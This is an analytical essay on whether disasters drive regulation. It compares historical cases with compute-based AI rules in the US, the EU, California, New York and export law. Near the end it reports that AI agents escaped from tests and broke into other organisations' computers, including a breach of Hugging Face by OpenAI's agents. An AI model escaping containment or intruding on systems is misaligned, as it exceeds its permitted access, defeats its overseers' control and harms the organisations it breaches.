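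The later collisions killed half as many people but were more directly relevant to the proposal, since civil and military controllers had been managing the same sky separately. The act also let the armed forces depart from the traffic rules in a military emergency, which probably made it easier for them to accept. The case shows how long it can take to build a regulator out of parts of existing ones, which testing or licensing AI models on a large scale might also require, though it isn't a direct precedent for any of the four levels.

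### Three Mile Island and inspection by the industry

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the company that had designed it urged his employer to send other plants new instructions, but none went out in time. The best-known American nuclear accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, followed on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck in the same way, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area and the clean-up eventually cost about $1 billion.

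After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) didn't need a new law to respond because it already had the power to license reactors. It stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and rewrote its requirements for training, control rooms and emergency plans. A presidential commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but President Carter and Congress kept the five-member structure and gave the chair more authority.

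In December 1979, less than nine months after the accident, the companies that ran the plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which writes standards, inspects plants and compares their performance. No law had prevented the companies from doing this earlier, but each had treated safety as its own affair. They learned from the accident that a mistake by one company could turn regulators and the public against all of them.

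INPO is an encouraging precedent for level 2, outside audit and testing, because it required neither deaths nor a statute. But the NRC backed it and could shut a plant down. Most American power companies were also regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing their problems to one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and would be much more reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect their operations.

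### Chernobyl and the two conventions

In 1984 and 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, drew up voluntary guidelines on how governments should warn and help each other after a nuclear accident. Governments showed little interest in making them binding. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within a few months, and estimates of later deaths from cancer vary widely. The Soviet authorities eventually moved more than 300,000 people out of the contaminated area. They did not tell other countries about the explosion until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later.

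The Soviet leadership quickly changed its position after being found out, and in May Mikhail Gorbachev called for an international warning system. Government experts met in Vienna and turned the guidelines into two treaties in about four weeks. IAEA members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One treaty requires countries to notify others promptly of an accident whose radiation could harm them, and the other sets out how countries ask for and provide help.

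The IAEA made this speed possible. It already had the Soviet Union as a member, experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and lawyers who could draft a treaty. A new forum would probably have needed years. Advocates of an international AI agreement often cite the case for this reason, but the commitments were modest. Governments promised to tell each other about accidents, though the nuclear powers kept the reporting of weapons accidents voluntary. Neither treaty limited the number of reactors or gave inspectors a right of entry. In the terms used for AI, this was a reporting duty between states, well short of level 4. A severe accident does not ensure even that much, since Fukushima in 2011, with the same severity rating, led only to a non-binding plan.

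### The Colonial Pipeline attack and powers already on the books

The quickest response followed an event in which nobody died. For years the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which also screens airline passengers, had given American pipeline companies voluntary advice on computer security. Congress had given it the power to order them to do more after the attacks of September 2001, but it had not used that power. Attempts at broader legislation had failed. In 2012 business groups helped to stop a Senate bill on the security of critical infrastructure, even after its sponsors had made its standards voluntary.

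On 7 May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of the Colonial Pipeline Company and demanded a ransom. The company shut down its pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast, and filling stations across the Southeast ran out of fuel. Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered the operators of important pipelines to report cyberattacks to the government within 12 hours, appoint a security coordinator and check their defences. A second order in July required specific protective measures. The operators could not block the orders, because the law let the TSA issue urgent orders without the usual public consultation. They objected that the July order was too rigid, and a year later the TSA replaced it with one that gave them more freedom in how to comply.

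By the definitions used for AI, this was an incident, not a disaster. It led to a binding reporting rule (level 1) and then to security requirements that went further, because Congress had delegated the power two decades earlier, after a disaster and for a different purpose.

### What the cases share

| Event | What existed the day before | Main result | Delay | Nearest level of AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
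| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | A four-year-old bill without approval before sale | Safety review before sale | About 8 months | 3 |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | A weakened bill on prices and effectiveness | Proof of effectiveness, control of trials | Under 3 months from the US news story | 3 |
| Grand Canyon, 1956 | A modernisation plan in preparation | One agency for the airspace | Almost 26 months | None directly |
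| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A licensing regulator and an ignored warning | INPO inspections, stricter NRC rules | Under 9 months for INPO | 2 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Voluntary guidelines and the IAEA | Treaties on warning and assistance | 5 months | 1, between states |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Voluntary advice and an unused power | Orders on reporting and security | 3 weeks | 1, then beyond |

The delays correlate more closely with the amount of legal and institutional work left to do than with the number of deaths. The TSA only had to use a power it already had, the drafters in Vienna had guidelines to copy, and Congress had bills in committee in 1938 and 1962. The only reform that took more than two years required a new agency. After an AI disaster, governments could probably require compute-based reporting about as fast as the TSA acted, wherever a statute already gave an agency the power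 to demand information. The American drug laws are an encouraging precedent for licensing, but the FDA had existed for decades when it gained the power to keep new drugs off the market. No American body has comparable experience of deciding whether a company may train or release a model.

The cases also had causes that investigators could identify quickly and explain in a sentence: a poisonous solvent, a sedative taken in pregnancy, two aircraft in the same airspace, a stuck valve. Each cause suggested at least part of the remedy. Chemists at the American Medical Association found the diethylene glycol within days of the first reports, and almost anyone could see that a test on a few animals would have revealed the danger. An AI disaster might be much harder to explain, particularly if people used the model as one tool among several. For the disaster to lead to compute-based rules, the model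 would also have to be large. If a criminal caused the disaster with a small model fine-tuned at home, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would look irrelevant, even to legislators who were eager to act.

Approval before sale is the strongest evidence in these cases that level 3 needs a disaster. The framework that the 1933 drafters had to work within did not allow for it, and four years of bills left it out, but it became law about eight months after the poisonings. This evidence is limited because it comes from one country and one kind of product, and the second law built on the first. The cases offer no precedent for verified limits. None of the six events led a government to cap how far a technology could advance, and the only treaty that resulted did not limit how many reactors a country could build.

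## Laws made without a disaster, and disasters that produced no law

In 1990, without a prior disaster, Britain passed a law requiring a licence for research on human embryos. This is similar to level 3, which requires permission before training or release. Rules on genetic engineering and ozone-depleting chemicals also came before anyone could identify a victim. Several disasters, however, led to no binding rules or to very late ones, and the shock of the Soviet satellite Sputnik led the US government to speed up its development of space technology.

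### Recombinant DNA: guidelines but no law

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA from different organisms and splice the pieces together to make recombinant DNA. Much of this work used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some researchers feared that they might accidentally create a new infectious disease. In 1974 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to postpone certain experiments. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that laboratories should use stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

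The guidelines bound only scientists who took NIH money, but *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that other federal agencies soon applied them to the research they funded and that most companies chose to comply. The guidelines included an element of level 3, because they prohibited some experiments and required researchers to get NIH approval before changing a project already under way. The rules came two years after the moratorium, although nobody had fallen ill.

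Congress did much less. Donald Fredrickson, who was director of NIH at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that a committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a new statute could extend the rules to everyone. Legislators introduced 12 bills in the Congress of 1977–78. Some would have licensed researchers and laboratories, and the strictest would have stopped all the research until someone had assessed the risk. In 1977, Time's *Doomsday* described federal legislation as "impending". One bill in each chamber got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

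Scientists had lobbied hard against the bills. Delegates to a 1973 conference had first raised the alarm, but four years later 137 delegates to the same annual conference signed a letter opposing Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Legislators also disagreed about whether federal law should override local rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had adopted standards slightly stricter than NIH's for Harvard and MIT. The House bill would have overridden such rules, but Kennedy wanted to keep them, as The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the lack of a law to such divisions.

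The fear was also fading. Experts on infection thought it very unlikely that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could cause an epidemic, and Fredrickson says that legislators steadily lost interest during 1977 and 1978. He preferred guidelines to a statute, so he had reasons to welcome their loss of interest, but the fate of a later bill supports his account. In 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson proposed only requiring companies and others outside the guidelines to notify the government of their work. This was a reporting rule, the mildest of the four levels, but people had stopped worrying and Congress took no action. A reporting rule may fail in Congress even if it puts little burden on industry, if no legislator has much to gain from it.

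Rules written before any harm rest on guesses about the danger, and NIH had overestimated it. Fredrickson admits that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision but had no procedure for it. NIH relaxed them from January 1979, and in 1981 it exempted work with the laboratory strain that about 80% of studies used. It could do this fairly easily because they were guidelines, whereas a compute threshold in a statute would be harder to correct. NIH could also withhold grants from scientists who broke the rules, and no government has that leverage over companies that pay for their own training runs.

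### Embryo research: a licence and a limit

In 1978, doctors in England delivered the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. The technique left spare embryos that scientists could study, and no British law governed that research. In 1982 the government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Her report, published in July 1984, recommended that a new authority license clinics and research, and that keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days should be a crime. The first trace of the body's axis appears at about that age. Warnock later defended setting the limit in days on the grounds that everyone can count them. Like a FLOP threshold, the 14-day limit is an easily counted stand-in for something much harder to define.

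The law took another six years, and for a while Parliament seemed more likely to ban embryo research than to license it. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to give initial approval to a bill banning it, and opponents stopped the bill only by running out the time for debate. Doctors and scientists set up a voluntary licensing body that year and began campaigning on the argument that embryo research could help prevent inherited disease. In April 1990 a London team reported the first pregnancies after testing embryos for such diseases. Days later, the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research under licence, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November.

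The act resembles a requirement for permission to train more closely than the American drug laws do, because a laboratory needs a licence before it starts a project, when there are no results to examine. The act also limits how far the research can go. No disaster preceded it, so a disaster is not strictly necessary for level 3.

An AI licence might not pass as easily. Only a few laboratories did embryo research, and little money was at stake. The scientists came to want a law because they feared a ban, whereas American biologists opposed one because it threatened to be stricter than the guidelines they already had. The 14-day limit also ruled out nothing that researchers could do when Parliament set it, because nobody could then keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. Scientists only came close in 2016. The equivalent for AI would be a cap far above any training run that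 companies were planning, which they would probably resist much less than a cap on their next model.

### The ozone layer: a treaty before the proof

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. This theory and a fall in sales led the United States to ban most CFC sprays in 1978. DuPont, the largest producer, had argued for waiting two or three years for more research.

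Progress then stopped. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that scientists cut their estimates of the eventual ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4% in the early 1980s, the Reagan administration had little interest in further rules, and DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut production. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s.

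DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs in September 1986. It had identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth, but Maxwell and Briscoe explain that it lacked customers. The substitutes would cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so nobody would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. DuPont's managers also expected strict American rules, which would have hurt the company while its European rivals carried on as before. A treaty would bind those rivals too, and would make a low-margin business more profitable. The threat of domestic regulation therefore seems to have mattered as much as the development of substitutes, which is the usual explanation for DuPont's change of position.

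In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve production of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. The European Community had been the main opponent. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later told the Senate that his team had come across an official Community instruction typed on a French producer's letterhead. In 1990 governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out.

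Writers on AI often cite the ozone hole as a shock that made a treaty possible. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, describes the treaty as preventive. During the talks, he says, most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes, and nobody had measured an increase in ultraviolet light at ground level. The first strong evidence that CFCs caused the hole came about two weeks after the signing, and an international panel confirmed it the following March. Maxwell and Briscoe think the hole was a political trigger even before it was scientific proof, because the image of a hole frightened people in a way that a declining trend would not have. Both accounts can be true. Governments agreed to no cuts before the discovery and to large ones 28 months after it, but DuPont changed its position in between, which may explain part of the difference.

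The ozone hole was not a disaster under the definition used here, because it had caused no known deaths or large damage. The news in 1985 was a measurement of ozone loss that had been getting worse since about 1979. It worked as a warning shot because it made a larger danger believable. A test result could conceivably do the same for AI, but it would have to be as hard to dispute as an ozone reading, and developers can usually argue that a frightening result reflects an artificial test.

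The Montreal Protocol is the closest precedent so far for level 4, verified limits on training, because it imposed binding limits on a technology across rival countries, including the Soviet Union. It shows that governments can sometimes agree to such limits without a disaster. But the governments relied on each country's own production figures, not on inspectors, and nobody thought that falling behind in CFCs would make them lose a war. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated the market, and they could sell substitutes. Smith (1998) raises the possibility that governments would not have signed without the companies' assurance that these were feasible. In the subtitle of *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre calls the case "remarkably particular", and that seems right. A company that makes its money from ever larger models has no obvious substitute that a compute limit would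 help it sell.

### Fukushima: the same severity, a weaker agreement

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. More than 150,000 people left their homes. The accident received the same severity rating as Chernobyl, which had led to two treaties within five months. Six months after Fukushima, IAEA members agreed only on a voluntary plan. Switzerland then proposed amending an existing treaty so that countries would have to bring older plants closer to modern safety standards. The United States and Russia were among those that opposed this, and in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration.

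The IAEA was at least as capable in 2011 as it had been in 1986, so the lack of an institution can't explain the different responses to Chernobyl and Fukushima. Chernobyl showed that countries had no duty to warn each other, and accepting one cost governments almost nothing. After Fukushima, the remaining proposals would have required them to spend money on their own reactors. A compute-reporting agreement would be more like the post-Chernobyl treaties, whereas a limit on training would be much closer to what governments refused in 2015.

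The accident led many countries to agree on a voluntary plan, but it had larger effects within individual countries. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator the following year. Germany's parliament voted within four months to close all its reactors by 2022, although the accident had harmed nobody there. Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, which Angela Merkel's government had weakened months before the accident, and its anti-nuclear movement was decades old.

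### Three epidemics

SARS, a respiratory disease, killed almost 800 people in 2002–03, and China at first concealed how far it had spread. At the time, the International Health Regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The World Health Organization (WHO) had been working on a revision since 1995. Governments adopted it in May 2005, and since it took effect two years later, they have had to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying any event that might become an international emergency. SARS helped to produce this binding reporting duty, which is level 1 between states, although people sometimes list it among the warnings that governments ignored.

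Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, yet governments took on no new binding duties. WHO created an emergency programme and a fund for fast responses. Most of the deaths were in three poor countries with little influence over other governments. The case for new rules was also weaker because a duty to report outbreaks already existed, and the main failures were slow decisions and weak health systems.

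COVID-19 killed at least seven million people. In December 2021 governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and they adopted it by consensus on 20 May 2025, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). But countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous viruses and bacteria and the benefits that come from studying them. WHO has given them until May 2027 to agree.

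The countries negotiating the annex agree that pandemics are dangerous but disagree about what each side should get. Developing countries would have to share pathogen samples and genetic sequences quickly, and they want guaranteed vaccines in return. Richer countries want users to be able to obtain the sequences anonymously, which would make it almost impossible to hold a company to such a guarantee, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*.

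The United States has meanwhile left WHO and rejected the health-regulation amendments that other governments adopted in 2024. *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a press release from the US health department (HHS), objects that WHO could use the amendments to order lockdowns, although WHO's emergency recommendations are not binding. COVID-19 killed far more people than would die in most imagined AI disasters short of the worst, yet more than six years later the treaty it inspired binds nobody. The pandemic is strong evidence against counting on an AI catastrophe to bring rival governments together quickly, as some advocates expect, especially if those governments also disagree about who caused it, as they did about where the virus came from.

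### Equifax and the missing privacy law

In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a company that compiles credit records. They got in through a software flaw that could have been fixed months earlier. The data included names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, which banks use to check identity. The chief executive left, Congress held hearings, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay up to $700 million to settle claims by federal and state authorities.

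Congress passed a law in 2018 that let people freeze their credit records for free, but it has not passed a general privacy law. In 2022 a House committee approved a privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the floor, partly because legislators from California did not want a weaker federal law to override their state's own. The parties also fought over whether individuals could sue. A dispute over whether federal law should override state law had also helped stop the recombinant DNA bills in 1978.

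It isn't clear that the Equifax breach was a disaster. The breach cost the company more than $1 billion, but few people could prove that it had harmed them, and American prosecutors later blamed the Chinese military, which apparently never sold the data. Large AI incidents might also affect enormous numbers of people and leave hardly any identifiable victims. Judging by the response to Equifax, legislators would then fix the narrowest part of the problem.

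### Sputnik: a shock that led to more technology

The cases above concern shocks that might lead to restrictions, but Sputnik first led the United States to create new agencies. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It harmed nobody, but it suggested that Soviet rockets could soon carry nuclear weapons to American cities. President Eisenhower was less alarmed than most of his critics and wanted to control spending, yet he created a military research agency within five months and signed the law establishing NASA in July 1958. NASA could start quickly because it took over an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 employees. A treaty keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit followed only in 1967.

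The American response to Sputnik was fast and effective compared with the other cases here, and its purpose was to catch up. Something similar happened in AI on a smaller scale in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and the American investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, meaning that the United States should move faster. A disaster involving a rival's AI system could have the same effect if the public saw it mainly as evidence of what the rival could do. Reporting rules might survive, because a government in a race wants to know what its own companies are building, but licences and limits would probably become harder to pass than before.

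### Comparing the cases

The table adds these cases to the earlier ones. "Body" means an organisation able to draft or run the rules. The delay is counted from the event, or from the first official proposal if there was no event.

| Case | Disaster? | Binding rule? | Delay | Draft ready? | Body ready? | Cause clear? | Main opponent's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica ginger, 1930 | Yes | No | – | No | Yes | Yes | No strong opponent; people blamed the drinkers |
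| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Yes | Yes | 8 months | Yes, without approval before sale | Yes | Yes | Drug makers and growers: fewer seizures, looser limits |
| Grand Canyon, 1956 | Yes | Yes | 26 months | Partly | Partly | Yes | Commerce Department and armed forces: control of airspace |
| Sputnik, 1957 | No | Yes, to speed up | Under 10 months | No | Yes | Yes | Eisenhower: lower spending |
| Thalidomide, Britain, 1961 | Yes | Yes | Almost 7 years | No | No | Yes | Little open opposition; companies cooperated voluntarily |
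| Thalidomide, US, 1962 | Yes, mostly abroad | Yes | Under 3 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Drug makers: prices and patents |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No | Only for funded research | 2 years | Yes | Yes | No, harm was hypothetical | Biologists: freedom to experiment |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Borderline | Yes, under existing powers | Under 9 months for industry inspections | No | Yes | Yes | Power companies: independence |
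| Embryo research, 1984 | No | Yes | 6 years | Yes | Partly | Not applicable | Religious and anti-abortion groups: protecting embryos |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | No, a warning shot | Yes | 28 months | Partly | Yes | Only after signing | CFC makers: existing sales |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | 5 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Soviet Union: secrecy |
| SARS, 2003 | Yes | Yes | About 2 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Governments: sovereignty and trade |
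| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Not internationally | – | No | Yes | Yes | Nuclear states: cost of upgrades |
| Ebola, 2014 | Yes | No | – | No | Yes | Yes | Governments: cost |
| Equifax, 2017 | Borderline | No general law | – | Partly | Partly | Yes | Data businesses: free use of data |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Amended regulations; treaty not in force | Over 4 years | No | Yes | Origin disputed | Vaccine-producing countries: control of products |
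| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | No, an incident | Yes, under existing powers | 3 weeks | Partly | Yes | Yes | Pipeline operators: flexibility |

A disaster is not necessary for a licensing law, as British embryo research shows, or for an international limit on production, as the Montreal Protocol shows. Nor is a disaster sufficient, since only five of the ten clear disasters led to a new binding rule within three years, counting Fukushima by its international result. These findings are about technology in general. None of the cases is a verified limit on something that rival militaries wanted, so they do not test the strict claim about level 4.

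Whether a draft was ready seems to explain a great deal. At least part of one was ready in all five disasters that led to a binding rule within three years, and in none of the other five. Having an existing organisation was much less decisive, since four of those other five had one. But I would not trust this pattern very far, because it is easy to find a draft once a law exists. Before Fukushima, the IAEA had voluntary safety standards that governments could have made binding, much as they did with its guidelines after Chernobyl. If those standards counted as a draft, Fukushima would be an exception to the pattern.

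The table cannot show how much a disaster raises the chance of a law, because most of its cases were chosen because they are famous or contradict a popular claim. Adding years with neither a disaster nor a law, or routine safety rules that historians have overlooked, could completely change the comparison.

The apparent difference in speed depends partly on the starting date. The sulfanilamide law seems to have taken eight months and the embryo act six years, but the sulfanilamide law took five years from its first serious proposal.

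## Compute rules adopted without an AI disaster

No AI system has yet caused a disaster in the sense used here, so governments adopted every existing compute-based rule without one. The rules differ widely in what they require and how long they have lasted. Most require reporting, and the European Union's law also gives a regulator power to test models. The rules that require a company to get permission come from export law, where the main aim has been to slow down China.

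### An American order that lasted 448 days

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Developers had to disclose their current and planned training runs, how they protected those runs from attackers, who held the finished model's parameters, and what their own testers had found when they tried to make the model do harm. These provisions did not let officials stop a run, so this was level 1 oversight, although the test results gave officials some of the information that level 2 would provide.

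The order also required anyone with a cluster of chips capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and computing power. That is about 100,000 H100s, which would take about 23 days to perform 10^26 operations at half their peak speed. The order also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

Biden could require these reports without Congress because the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. But the Commerce Department then had to justify the reports on defence grounds. Its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), argues at length that makers of military equipment will need reliable AI models and says much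 less about danger to the public. Republicans objected that Biden had stretched a law about defence supplies, and their 2024 election platform promised to repeal his executive order.

The department started with a compulsory survey of developers in January 2024. The rule it proposed that September would have required quarterly reports covering plans for the next six months, with 30 days to answer any follow-up questions. The proposal also raised the networking speed that defined a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, a change the order allowed, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order through another executive order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). He did not change the Defense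 Production Act, so a later president could bring back a similar duty just as quickly, provided Congress keeps that law in force.

Trump's own order of June 2026 returned to some of the same concerns. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials decide which models qualify by secretly testing their hacking abilities, not by measuring training compute, and companies can decline to take part. This is a voluntary form of level 2. The administration had dropped the compute threshold and the legal duty, but it still wanted early access to the most advanced models.

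### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's law is the most demanding compute-based measure in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do large-scale harm across the EU. Unless the developer persuades the Commission that its model is an exception, it must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

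These provisions nearly failed. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and the European Parliament wanted to add duties for the models behind chatbots. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for those models and suggested codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a young company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, that they hoped could compete with American companies. The compromise reached that December put light duties on most general-purpose models and heavier ones on those above the compute threshold, which were mostly American at the time. The threshold probably made the deal easier by sparing the companies that the objecting governments cared about the heavier duties. The deal was also easier because the compute provisions were a small part of a much larger law that most governments already wanted.

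The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the requests covered how companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In November the office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

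Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. It had not done so by early December. One obstacle is that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts think this exemption covers the breaches, while a Commission official argues that the act can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the strongest compute-based law in the world covers little of what a model does inside the company building it.

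### Two bills in California

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it by large majorities that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener also sponsored and which used the same compute threshold. No AI disaster occurred between the two bills, so comparing them shows what besides a disaster can change a law's chances.

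| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Required, with a published version | Required and published |
| Release | Forbidden if it creates an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Allowed once the developer publishes a report on the model |
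| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, though developers must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who could train a covered model | No such duty |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the training compute, and 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

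SB 1047 fits best between levels 2 and 3. Its audits were level 2. Its ban on unreasonably risky releases went further, but no official had to approve a release in advance. The developer would judge the risk itself and might have to defend that judgement in court. SB 53 kept the reporting but removed nearly everything that could have delayed a model, so it belongs at level 1.

Under SB 1047, using more than 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains. SB 53 instead adds the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the model's total, which suits current training methods better.

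OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Opponents also feared that developers would stop publishing models for anyone to download, since developers can't control how people use those models. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without endorsing it. Anthropic did endorse SB 53, and Meta called it a step towards balanced regulation. OpenAI still preferred federal rules and asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European ones, but the industry's campaign against SB 53 was much quieter than its campaign against SB 1047 the year before.

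In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 used the same 10^26 threshold, so that objection can't have been decisive. He had meanwhile asked a group of experts for advice, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the report, so Newsom could sign a bill that matched his own experts' advice.

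The leading companies were also already doing much of what the bill required. Several had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety plans, and those that signed the EU's code of practice had to write similar documents. Newsom had another reason to act, because Trump had revoked the federal reporting order and the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. I think the lower cost to developers mattered most, because it explains both the quieter opposition and the governor's change of mind.

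### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest provision in much the same way. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amended act has the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test as SB 53, and no longer bans risky releases. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The act is stricter than California's law in one respect, giving developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

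Illinois followed with SB 315, which became law on 6 July 2026, a few days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The breach therefore could not have prompted the law.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he can't revoke them himself as he revoked Biden's order. The courts would have to strike them down, or Congress would have to pass a law that pre-empts, or overrides, them.

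### Permission through export law

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. American officials acted out of fear that China would use the chips for weapons and surveillance, not in response to an accident, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already let them do so without asking Congress. The controls are based on a chip's performance, not the FLOP used to train a model, and they deny access to the chip's buyer. Nvidia soon designed slightly weaker chips for China that fell just outside the limits, and a year later the department rewrote the limits to cover them. Developers could similarly avoid a training threshold by stopping a run just short of it.

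The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 came closer than any other government measure to requiring permission based on training compute. It would have extended chip licensing to most of the world and required a licence to export the parameters of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the administration said the rule would have stifled innovation.

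The same administration then used export law to restrict AI models in a new way. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). The government did not publish its order, but Anthropic said it concerned ways of getting round the models' safeguards, which it considered minor. According to Just Security, the department probably relied on its power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reports that the department withdrew the order on 30 June.

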